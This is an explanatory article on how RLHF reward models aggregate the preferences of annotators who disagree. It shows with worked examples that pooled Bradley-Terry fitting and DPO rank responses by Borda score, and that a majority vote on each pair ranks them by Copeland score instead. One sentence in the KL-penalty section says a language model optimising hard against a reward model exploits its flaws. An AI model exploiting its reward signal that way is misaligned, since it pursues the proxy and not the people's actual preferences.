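# Average reward versus pairwise preference aggregation in RLHF with differing annotators

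## Two ways to combine annotators who disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A separate reward model then learns to give each response a single numerical score that accounts for those choices, and further training pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses. The method relies on people usually being able to tell which of two answers is better, even when nobody could write down a formula for a good one.

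The comparisons come from many people, but the reward model produces only one number per response. This causes little difficulty when the annotators want roughly the same thing. When they do not, the procedure strikes some balance between them, whether or not anyone chose it. One way to combine their preferences is to score each response by the mean of the rewards that the annotators attach to it. Another is to use the comparisons to rank responses by how often they win or by how many rivals they beat. These methods can produce different winners for the same population, even if every annotator answers honestly and without error.

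### From comparisons to a trained model

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3, is the template for RLHF in language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking implies a preference within every pair, so ranking nine responses yields 36 comparisons. The researchers trained the reward model on these comparisons. Finally, the language model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely.

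*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats this as the canonical recipe, but notes that RLHF is now only one part of a longer process called post-training. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers and use AI systems to supply some of the preference labels.

For each comparison, a reward model's training data needs only the prompt, two responses and the annotator's choice between them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. In response to a question about who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer. In some interfaces, annotators also rate how strongly they prefer one response,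 on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert notes that developers who collected these ratings still reduced them to a plain choice before training the reward model.

To get from choices to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Fix a prompt, and let $r(y)$ be the reward of response $y$. The model sets the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ at

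$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A reward gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%, so the curve flattens quickly. The function that turns a gap into a probability is called the link function. Here it is the logistic function $\sigma$, though other choices are possible. Because the formula uses only gaps, adding 100 to every reward would leave each probability unchanged. As Liu and colleagues stress, comparisons can therefore identify differences in reward but not absolute levels.

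Training then looks for the rewards under which the recorded choices are most probable. In practice the reward model is itself a language model whose last layer outputs one number. For each comparison, with $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one, training lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y^+)-r(y^-)\big),$$

which is large when the reward model scores the rejected response higher, and close to zero when it scores the preferred one far above the other.

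The final step needs a brake. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a language model that optimises hard against it will exploit the imperfections. Developers therefore penalise the language model for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model's probability distribution over responses.) Writing $\pi$ for the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy, the objective is to maximise

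$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training finds the exact optimum, the result has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\lambda}.$$

Training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a reward gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by about seven. For this reason, Halpern, Micha and colleagues warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the finished policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy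 directly on the comparisons. In the idealised setting of *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), DPO produces the same policy as RLHF.

### Annotators of different types

The Bradley-Terry model has a single reward function, so it treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a common standard. An agreement rate cannot by itself show whether annotators disagree because they make errors or because they have different preferences. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which is compatible with either explanation. If everyone has the same rewards but picks the better response only 84% of the time, two annotators will agree on about 73% of pairs. They will agree equally often if nobody makes errors but, on each pair, 84% of people prefer one response and 16% prefer the other.

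Other evidence suggests that annotators are often divided. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews research that traces disagreement to ambiguous texts, subjective interpretation and plural values. It also cites PRISM, whose 1,500 participants from 75 countries showed preferences that depend on the person and the context. Ouyang and colleagues were careful to describe InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers. Lambert still lists it as an open question whether developers should treat disagreement as noise or as signal.

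*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical case. A company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions, and asks its customers which replies they find helpful. Some replies mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something else, but the information may determine whether the low-income minority can afford college. A customer's income affects the label, but the comparisons are anonymous, so income is not an input to the reward model.

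A convenient way to describe such a population comes from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They sort people into types, where an annotator type is a group whose members share one reward function. Let type $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of the population and give response $y$ the reward $r_k(y)$. Each type on its own follows the Bradley-Terry model. The win rate of $y$ against $y'$, which is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers $y$, is then a mixture:

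$$P(y \succ y') = \sum_k w_k\,\sigma\big(\eta\,(r_k(y)-r_k(y'))\big).$$

The factor $\eta$ is the choice sharpness. Annotators choose almost at random when $\eta$ is small and almost always pick the response with the higher reward when it is large. As $\eta \to \infty$, choices become noise-free, and $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of the population that gives $y$ the higher reward, plus half the share that is indifferent.

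### Rules for ranking the responses

The average reward of a response is the mean of the types' rewards, weighted by their shares:

$$\bar r(y)=\sum_k w_k\, r_k(y).$$

Economists and philosophers call this quantity utilitarian welfare, and papers on RLHF also call it expected or average utility. Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards raises every average equally, so it doesn't change the ranking, but doubling those rewards gives that type more influence. An average therefore makes sense only if different people's rewards are on a common scale. Gölz and colleagues impose one by requiring every reward to lie between 0 and 1.

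The remaining rules use only win rates. They come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into a collective decision. Here, the candidates are responses and the voters are annotators.

Pairwise majority places $y$ above $y'$ whenever

$$P(y \succ y') > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others, and it may not exist. For example, if three equally large groups of annotators rank responses $a, b, c$ in the orders $a\,b\,c$, $b\,c\,a$ and $c\,a\,b$, then two thirds of annotators prefer $a$ to $b$, two thirds prefer $b$ to $c$, and two thirds prefer $c$ to $a$. The majority preference is cyclic even though each annotator's preferences are consistent.

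The Copeland score avoids the circle by counting victories. It is the number of other responses that $y$ beats by pairwise majority:

$$C(y) = \#\{\,y' \neq y : P(y \succ y') > \tfrac{1}{2}\,\}.$$

In the circular case, each response scores 1, so they all tie. Winning a comparison with 51% of the population adds as much to a response's Copeland score as winning with 99%.

Margins do matter for the Borda score, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century French scholar Jean-Charles de Borda. It is a response's average win rate against opponents drawn from the comparison distribution $D$, the distribution that supplies the responses shown to annotators:

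$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

Voting theorists usually define the Borda rule by points. Each voter ranks $m$ candidates and gives $m-1$ points to the first, $m-2$ to the second, and so on down to 0 for the last. A candidate's points on one ballot equal the number of rivals it beats on that ballot, so adding up points over voters gives the same total as adding up pairwise wins, as Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* shows. If choices are noise-free and all $m$ responses are equally likely to appear, a response's average points per annotator equal the sum of its win rates against its rivals. Its Borda score $B(y)$ is that sum plus one half (for the draw of a response against itself), divided by $m$, so the two versions always rank the responses in the same order.

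### One population, three winners

Consider three responses and three annotator types, with noise-free choices and every response equally likely to appear in a comparison. The entries are rewards.

| Annotator type | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (55%) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 2 (25%) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Type 3 (20%) | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The numbers are invented, but they could describe the Pell Grant case, where $c$ would be the reply that mentions the grant and type 3 would be the students who need it.

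Only type 1 prefers $a$ to either $b$ or $c$, but type 1 makes up 55% of the population, so $a$ wins both contests. Types 1 and 2, who together make up 80%, prefer $b$ to $c$. Pairwise majority therefore yields the order $a$, $b$, $c$, with Copeland scores of 2, 1 and 0.

A response's Borda points are the sum of its win rates against its rivals. Response $a$ has a win rate of 0.55 against each rival, for a total of 1.10. Response $b$ has 0.45 against $a$ and 0.80 against $c$, for a total of 1.25. Response $c$ has 0.45 against $a$ and 0.20 against $b$, for a total of 0.65. So $b$ comes first. It narrowly loses to $a$ head to head, but nobody ranks it last, and its large win over $c$ more than offsets that loss.

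The average rewards are

- for $a$: 0.55 × 2 = 1.10;
- for $b$: 0.55 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 1.25;
- for $c$: 0.25 × 1 + 0.20 × 10 = 2.25.

Here $c$ wins by a wide margin, and the full order is $c$, $b$, $a$, the reverse of the majority order. Nearly all of $c$'s average comes from a fifth of the population. Dividing every reward by ten, to bring them between 0 and 1 as Gölz and colleagues require, would not change the order or that group's share of $c$'s average.

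If the 10 in the table is changed to a 2, type 3 still ranks $c$ first, $b$ second and $a$ last. Its annotators make the same choices as before, so no win rate changes, but the average reward of $c$ drops from 2.25 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 = 0.65.

| Score | a | b | c | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland score | 2 | 1 | 0 | a, b, c |
| Borda points | 1.10 | 1.25 | 0.65 | b, a, c |
| Average reward, type 3 gives c 10 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 2.25 | c, b, a |
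| Average reward, type 3 gives c 2 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 0.65 | b, a, c |

The averages now equal the Borda points, whatever the shares of each type. After the change, every type gives its favourite response 2, its next choice 1 and its last choice 0, which is how Borda's rule assigns points. Borda points are what the average reward would be if everyone's rewards were evenly spaced over the same range. In the original table, type 3 departs from that pattern by enough to change which response wins, since $c$ has the highest average whenever type 3's reward for it exceeds 5.

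A reward model has to produce some order from such data, but it cannot reproduce the win rates, because no single set of Bradley-Terry rewards fits them. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds that $a$ beats $c$ equal the odds that $a$ beats $b$ times the odds that $b$ beats $c$. If $a$ beats $b$ 55% of the time and $b$ beats $c$ 80% of the time, then $a$ must beat $c$ about 83% of the time, but in this population it does so only 55% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that a mixture of Bradley-Terry models is not itself a Bradley-Terry model. Training therefore returns a compromise, the reward function of what Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical user", who need not resemble any actual annotator.

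The ranking that RLHF learns from annotators who disagree depends on how their labels are collected and processed before the reward model is fitted. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take a majority vote on the labels for each pair before fitting, and that the ranking then follows the Copeland score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues (2025) that RLHF agrees with pairwise majority if a single evaluator labels each comparison. None of these procedures is designed to rank responses by average reward, though the altered table shows that one of them can still produce that ranking. We therefore need to find out which ranking a given training procedure follows, and how far apart the annotators'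 rewards must be before the choice of ranking changes which response wins.

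## What a reward model learns from mixed annotators

Suppose a developer pools the labels from all annotators and fits one Bradley-Terry reward model to them. The resulting ranking can be derived in a few lines of calculus. The proof below is from Halpern and colleagues.

### From the loss to the Borda score

Fix a prompt. The two responses in each comparison are independent draws from the comparison distribution $D$, and a randomly drawn annotator picks one of them. As the number of comparisons grows without limit, the training loss approaches the population loss

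$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim D}\Big[P(y\succ y')\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\Big].$$

This formula depends on the annotator types only through the win rates $P$. Two populations with the same win rates therefore produce the same reward model, even if their members' rewards are very different.

Assume that the model can give every response whatever score it likes, independently of the others. To find the best scores, differentiate the loss with respect to a single score $r(y)$. Take one rival $z$. The comparisons that $y$ wins contribute $-P(y\succ z)\,[1-\sigma(r(y)-r(z))]$ to the derivative, because a higher $r(y)$ explains them better. The comparisons that $y$ loses contribute $[1-P(y\succ z)]\,\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$. The two add up to $\sigma(r(y)-r(z))-P(y\succ z)$, and averaging over rivals gives

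$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)-P(y\succ z)\Big].$$

Inside the brackets is the win rate that the model predicts for $y$ against $z$, minus the true one. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so every response that appears in the data satisfies

$$B(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\Big].$$

The left side is the Borda score, so the fit matches each response's average win rate exactly, though it may get individual pairs wrong.

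We still need to show that a higher Borda score means a higher reward. Define $f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}[\sigma(t-r(z))]$, the average win rate of a response with score $t$. Every response is compared with responses drawn from the same distribution $D$, so $B(y)=f(r(y))$ for every $y$. Since $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, $f$ is too. Hence $B(y)>B(y')$ exactly when $r(y)>r(y')$.

For the three-response population in the previous section, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.63 for $a$ and 0.84 for $b$, with the score of $c$ set to 0.

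| Pair | True win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| a over c | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| b over c | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The model's prediction for every pair is off by ten percentage points. For the first pair, it predicts that 55% of annotators prefer $b$ to $a$, when in fact 55% prefer $a$ to $b$. But the errors for each response cancel, so its fitted win rates add up to its Borda points, which are 1.10 for $a$, 1.25 for $b$ and 0.65 for $c$. Response $c$ ranks last even though it has by far the highest average reward, because the reward of 10 that type 3 assigns to it does not enter the loss.

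### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes unlimited data, a score for each response that can be set independently, and pairs of independently drawn responses. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice. Datasets contain a few responses per prompt, and most pairs receive one label. The reward model is a neural network with shared parameters, so training cannot change one response's score without changing others.

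Independence matters because it lets a single function $f$ apply to every response. A response shown mainly against weak rivals will win often, but the fit will discount those wins, much as a chess rating does. Its reward can then end up below that of a response with a lower average win rate. The InstructGPT procedure stays fairly close to the assumption because contractors ranked all of the sampled responses to a prompt, so each response was compared with all the others. Even under independent draws, the Borda score depends on which responses the developer shows annotators, a weakness discussed in the next section.

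If everyone prefers one response to all the rest, the loss keeps falling as that response's score rises, so no finite set of scores minimizes it. Siththaranjan and colleagues solve this by adding a penalty $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\sum_y r(y)^2$ to the loss, assuming every pair is equally likely to appear. The penalty makes the minimum unique and adds the term $\rho\,r(y)$ to the condition on each response. That term also increases with $r(y)$, so the same argument shows that the scores still follow the Borda order.

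### An old identity and its new reading

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind the theorem to Ernst Zermelo, who in 1929 treated the scoring of tournaments as a maximum likelihood problem. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Ford in 1957, and Daniels (1969) and Jech (1983) restated it. All of them assumed that the outcomes come from a Bradley-Terry model, in which each player has a true strength. Under that assumption, the link between scores and average wins causes no problem, because the strongest player also wins most often. Anderson and colleagues (2009) came closest to the form above, which does not require true strengths.

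Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF, crediting Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar work on rankings from pairwise data. They added the idea that the win rates might be averages over "hidden context", their term for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. In their model, a response has a reward $u(y,h)$ that depends on a hidden variable $h$, and the annotator picks whichever response has the higher reward for the current $h$. The win rate is the average outcome over all values of $h$.

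If $h$ is the annotator's identity, this is the population of types from the previous section with noise-free choices. But $h$ can also be the day of the week on which someone gave the label, a passing error of judgment, or the labelling instructions. In Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, for example, people judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A developer who trains on both kinds without recording which criterion was used gets a Borda ranking in which the two criteria take the place of voters.

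The theorem covers all these cases because its proof uses only win rates. The reward model also learns only from win rates, so it cannot distinguish between the cases.

### Direct preference optimisation inherits the ranking

DPO skips the reward model, so one might hope that it also escapes the Borda rule. It does not, because it minimises the same loss in different variables. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives

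$$r(y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\text{constant}.$$

DPO uses the first term on the right as the score of $y$ in the Bradley-Terry loss. Shirali and colleagues call this score the policy's induced reward. The constant drops out because the loss depends only on differences between scores. If the policy can take any form, its ratios to the reference policy can take any relative values, so optimizing over policies is equivalent to optimizing over unrestricted scores. The minimum therefore satisfies the same condition as before. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with enough data, $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ ranks responses by Borda score.

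The theorem is about the ratio, and a response with a high ratio is not necessarily likely. Suppose the reference policy gives $a$ a probability of 90% and $b$ and $c$ 5% each. With $\lambda=0.1$ and the scores fitted above, training multiplies the odds of $b$ over $a$ by about eight. The probability of $a$ is then roughly 69%, that of $b$ is 31%, and that of $c$ is close to zero. The Borda winner, $b$, has gained the most but is still less likely than $a$. The same holds for RLHF with a separate reward model.

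Shirali and colleagues add that another direct method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), trains the policy to maximise the Borda score itself.

### Taking a vote on each pair first

To try to remove noise, a developer can also collect several labels for each pair, keep only the majority choice, and fit the reward model to these majority labels. However, this changes the ranking.

Imagine that the vote on each pair involves a very large number of annotators. The recorded win rate of $y$ over $z$ is then 1 if $P(y\succ z)>\tfrac12$, 0 if $P(y\succ z)<\tfrac12$, and one half for a tie. The Borda theorem applies to these recorded win rates as it would to any others. With $m$ equally likely responses and no ties, the average recorded win rate of $y$ is

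$$\frac{C(y)+\tfrac12}{m},$$

where $C(y)$ is the Copeland score. The fitted reward therefore puts responses in Copeland order. A response that wins all its votes would get an infinite score, so here the fit needs a penalty like the one that Siththaranjan and colleagues add. In the three-response population, voting first moves $a$ from second place to first.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller case in which five people compare three colours. From best to worst, two people rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Red has 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2. Yet blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, because three people rank it first. A reward model favours red if it is fitted to the pooled labels and blue if it is fitted to majority labels.

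Suppose a new panel of annotators votes each time a pair comes up, and the majority decides which response wins. With three voters per panel, a response that 55% of people prefer wins about 57% of the time, and one that 80% prefer wins about 90% of the time. In the three-response population, $b$ still leads $a$ by 1.32 points to 1.15, and $a$ overtakes $b$ only when the panels reach 19 members. Small panels move the win rates slightly towards 0 and 1 and leave the ranking close to Borda's, unless the majorities are lopsided or the scores are nearly tied.

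*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when a single evaluator, the smallest possible panel, labels each pair. With one label per pair, the recorded majority is that label, and a response's Copeland score on the recorded data is its number of wins. If the evaluator is a random member of a divided population, the expected number of wins is the sum of the response's win rates, which is its Borda points. Agreement with the recorded majority is therefore compatible with a Borda ranking of the population.

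Halpern and colleagues' examples of this practice include OpenAI's 2020 project on learning to summarise from human feedback and Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a written set of principles guides the comparisons. They do not describe how either project collected votes. Constitutional AI is also an awkward example because a language model supplies its harmlessness labels, so there are no human annotators to be outvoted on them.

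A developer can collect labels before choosing either rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda and Copeland scores are both functions of the win rates. With a model that predicts win rates for pairs of responses, instead of scores for single responses, a developer could compute either one afterwards. They also prove that, among the rules that give points for each place on a ballot, only Borda's rule and rescaled versions of it can be computed from win rates. Plurality voting, which counts first places, requires whole rankings.

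### Whose preferences carry weight

The Borda theorem describes the order of the responses but is less helpful for working out how much influence each annotator has on the fitted reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) work this out under stronger assumptions in *The Sign Estimator*.

They assume linear rewards. A feature map $\phi$ turns each response into a list of numbers, such as the last hidden layer of a language model, and type $k$ has a reward vector $v_k$ with $r_k(y)=v_k\cdot\phi(y)$. The direction of $v_k$ records what the type wants, and its length records how large the type's reward gaps are, with the choice sharpness already included. Write $X=\phi(y)-\phi(y')$ for the feature difference between the two responses in a comparison. The fitted reward is linear as well, with vector $\hat v$. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero now gives one equation per feature:

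$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma(X\cdot\hat v)\,X\big]=\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma(X\cdot v_k)\,X\big].$$

If every response had a feature of its own, this would be the Borda condition again. Aouad and colleagues instead let $X$ follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Stein's lemma, a standard identity for such distributions, turns $\mathbb{E}[g(X)X]$ into $\Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(X)]$. Here $\nabla g$ is $\sigma'(X\cdot v)\,v$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic curve. Applying the lemma to both sides and cancelling $\Sigma$ leaves

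$$\hat v\;\propto\;\sum_k w_k\,\omega_k\,v_k,\qquad \omega_k=\mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma'(X\cdot v_k)\big].$$

The average reward has the vector $\sum_k w_k v_k$. The fitted vector has the same form, but with an extra weight $\omega_k$ on each type. Since $\sigma'=\sigma(1-\sigma)$, this weight is the average variance of the type's choices. A pair contributes 0.25 to that average if the annotator is equally likely to choose either option, and about 0.01 if the annotator is 99% sure. The fit therefore gives indecisive annotators more influence relative to decisive ones than the average reward does.

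If features are uncorrelated and have unit variance, a type whose reward vector has length 1 gets a weight of about 0.207, and a type with length 10 gets about 0.039. A type's pull on the fitted vector is its weight times its length, which is 0.21 in the first case and 0.39 in the second. Rewards ten times as large therefore less than double the pull, whereas in an average they would count ten times as much. Another factor of ten adds almost nothing, because the weight then falls in proportion to one over the length and the pull levels off near 0.4. The conclusion by Aouad and colleagues that people with negligible variance in their choices are ignored in the limit is therefore too strong. Very decisive annotators end up counting equally, by headcount, whether their reward gaps are large or enormous, because the labels record only which response won.

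The distortion can change which features the reward model rewards. In a counterexample from the same authors, half the population has the reward vector $(2,-1)$ and the other half has $(0,1)$. Let the first feature be accuracy and the second be length. The first group strongly values accuracy and mildly dislikes long answers, while the second group only cares about length and likes long answers. The average is $(1,0)$, so length has no effect on average reward. But the first group is more decisive, so it gets a weight of about 0.14 against 0.21 for the second group, and the fitted vector points along $(1,\,0.23)$. The reward model will prefer an answer that is one unit longer and 0.2 units less accurate, although its average reward is lower.

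The exact weights depend on normally distributed features, which real text may not have, but the cap on influence doesn't require that assumption. Aouad and colleagues also consider a single pair in which 70% of people prefer the first response by a reward gap of 1 and 30% prefer the second by a gap of $M$. The first response wins at least 0.7 × 0.73, or 51%, of the comparisons however large $M$ becomes, so it always gets the higher fitted reward. With $M=10$, its average reward is 2.3 below the second response's. Aouad and colleagues propose a different loss, the sign estimator, to correct the bias. Its conditions are discussed with the methods for recovering the average.

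### When the model cannot score each response freely

When the reward model can score each response freely, it is guaranteed to respect unanimous preferences. If every annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$, then $y$ beats every other response at least as often as $y'$ does, and it also beats $y'$ head to head. So $y$ has a higher Borda score and therefore a higher reward. Social choice theorists call this property unanimity or Pareto optimality, and every standard voting rule has it.

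The safeguard can fail when the reward model has fewer free parameters than there are responses. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear rewards on fixed features. The construction starts with three responses at the points $a=(2,1)$, $b=(1,1)$ and $c=(0,0)$. One group of annotators has the reward vector $(1,1)$ and ranks them $a, b, c$, while the other has $(-1,0)$ and ranks them $c, b, a$.

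If the first group makes up 60% of the population, the Borda points are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, and by symmetry the score of $b$ must lie halfway between the other two. A linear reward with weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ gives $a$ the score $2v_1+v_2$, $b$ the score $v_1+v_2$ and $c$ the score 0. The score of $b$ is halfway only if $v_2=0$, so the best fit, about $(0.27,\,0)$, gives the second feature no weight.

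Now suppose each response has a near-copy, and the copy of $c$ is at $c'=(-\delta,\,2\delta)$ for a tiny $\delta>0$. The first group's reward for $c'$ is $-\delta+2\delta=\delta$, and the second group's is also $\delta$. Both groups therefore prefer $c'$ to $c$, which is worth 0 to each of them. But the fitted reward of $c'$ is about $-0.27\delta$, so the model ranks it below $c$. The unanimous labels favor the correct ranking, but the two responses have almost the same features, so the model can barely separate their scores. Ranking them correctly would reduce the loss very little, so the disputed comparisons between distant responses determine the weights.

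Changing the loss does not help much, because Ge and colleagues show that the same failure affects every loss in a broad convex family, including the logistic and hinge losses. Voting on each pair first does not help either, since any linear rule that uses only majority preferences can also reverse a unanimous one. Ge and colleagues construct a variant of Copeland's rule that avoids the problem by considering only rankings consistent with every unanimous preference. It works on the ranking directly instead of minimising a loss, as training usually does.

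Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to the reward vector's limited length. With one annotator and a vector whose length may not exceed 1, the model cannot make all score gaps large. Training therefore favours the comparisons that reduce the loss most, which are those between responses far apart in feature space or in directions that come up often. The model can then reverse a comparison between responses close together in feature space, even though nobody disagrees about anything. With several annotators, no explicit limit is necessary. When people disagree about a pair, any large gap in its scores produces a high loss on one side's labels, and this keeps the vector short.

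Hollender and Kraiczy show that the failure persists in more flexible models. It occurs when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, even with just three annotators, two of whom agree on everything. It also occurs for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable bounds on their parameters. For each polynomial degree, they build a new set of responses, and the number of responses grows with the square of the degree. If the set of responses is fixed instead, a flexible enough model can assign scores freely, so the Borda theorem and its guarantee apply again. But no model of fixed size has that guarantee for every set of responses it might have to score.

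We cannot infer from these constructed examples how often a deployed reward model reverses a preference that everyone shares. Halpern and colleagues describe fixed features as a convenient special case, since developers often train the feature map along with the final layer. Large groups of annotators are also seldom unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think the failure matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles. If one answer is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another, disagreement among the principles cannot explain why a reward model scores the worse answer higher.

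Their own remedy is to balance the comparison data. For linear rewards, they prove that unanimity holds, under some further conditions, when the feature differences in the comparisons all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. No group of comparisons then dominates the fit. Natural samples of text will not meet this condition, but developers can move some way towards it by choosing which pairs to send to annotators and how heavily to weight them. Even with these ideal data, the fitted ranking can contradict a consistent majority order.

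## How the rankings come apart

When annotators disagree, a reward model that can score each response freely ranks responses by Borda score. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward for three reasons. Borda scores use win rates, which compress strong preferences, so a large loss to a few people counts for less than it does in the average. This compression also helps compromise responses against responses that some people love. Finally, a response's Borda score depends on which other responses annotators saw, while its average reward does not. Unless otherwise noted, the examples below use Bradley-Terry choices with a sharpness of 1.

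### Win rates compress strong preferences

Suppose that replacing an old response with a new one gives 70% of annotators 1 more unit of reward and costs the other 30% 4 units. The average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so the new response has the lower average reward. Its win rate is

$$0.7\,\sigma(1)+0.3\,\sigma(-4)=0.7\times 0.731+0.3\times 0.018=0.517.$$

The new response wins, and a reward model fitted to these labels will score it higher. Averaging the gaps first and then applying the logistic function would give $\sigma(-0.5)=0.378$, and the new response would lose. The results differ because the logistic function is nonlinear, so the average of $\sigma(\text{gap})$ is not $\sigma(\text{average gap})$. Shirali and colleagues trace DPO's failure to this difference. The policy that is best for average reward encodes the average gap between two responses, while the labels reflect the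 average of $\sigma(\text{gap})$, and DPO assumes that applying $\sigma$ to the average gap gives the same value.

The curve compresses the loss, which we can measure by how far each annotator moves the win rate from one half. Someone who gains 1 picks the new response 73.1% of the time, 23.1 percentage points above an even split. Someone who loses 4 picks it 1.8% of the time, 48.2 points below. The loss is four times as large as the gain but moves the win rate only about 2.1 times as far. Even an unlimited loss would move it only 2.16 times as far. With 2.33 people gaining for each one who loses, the new response would still win, as in the 70/30 example from Aouad and colleagues. By the same arithmetic, if the members of a group each gain 1 from a response, that response always wins once the group exceeds 68.4% of the population, however much everyone else loses.

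A response can win most comparisons even if it badly hurts a small group. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, everyone rates the first response 0.5. 90% of people rate the second response 1, but the other 10% find it offensive and rate it −10. The second response wins 56% of comparisons, although its average reward is −0.1, compared with 0.5 for the first.

In the Pell Grant case, a minority has a lot to gain. Suppose 80% of the chatbot's customers come from high-income families, and a reply about the grant lowers the reward by 1 for each of them and raises it by 6 for each low-income student. The average gap is −0.8 + 1.2 = 0.4 in favour of mentioning the grant. The reply's win rate is 0.8 × 0.269 + 0.2 × 0.998 = 0.415, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave the information out.

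The win rate still partly reflects how strongly people feel. If reading about the grant lowers high-income students' reward by only 0.4, the win rate rises to 0.521 and the reply wins, even though 80% of customers would still rather read something else. People who hardly care choose almost at random, so their labels nearly cancel out and the low-income students decide the result. With noise-free choices, which Siththaranjan and colleagues assume in their analysis, the reply would win exactly 20% of comparisons however little the majority minded it.

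### Compromise responses gain

Compression systematically favours one kind of response. In an example with ratings from Shirali and colleagues, three equally common types of annotator rate a short, a medium and a long summary of the same text.

| Annotator type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

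The medium summary has the lowest average. Against the short one, it offers types A and C a gain of 1 each and costs type B 3, so its win rate is

$$\tfrac13\big[\sigma(1)+\sigma(-3)+\sigma(1)\big]=0.503.$$

By symmetry, the medium summary also beats the long one with a win rate of 0.503, and the short and long summaries tie. The medium summary therefore ranks first under both Borda and pairwise majority.

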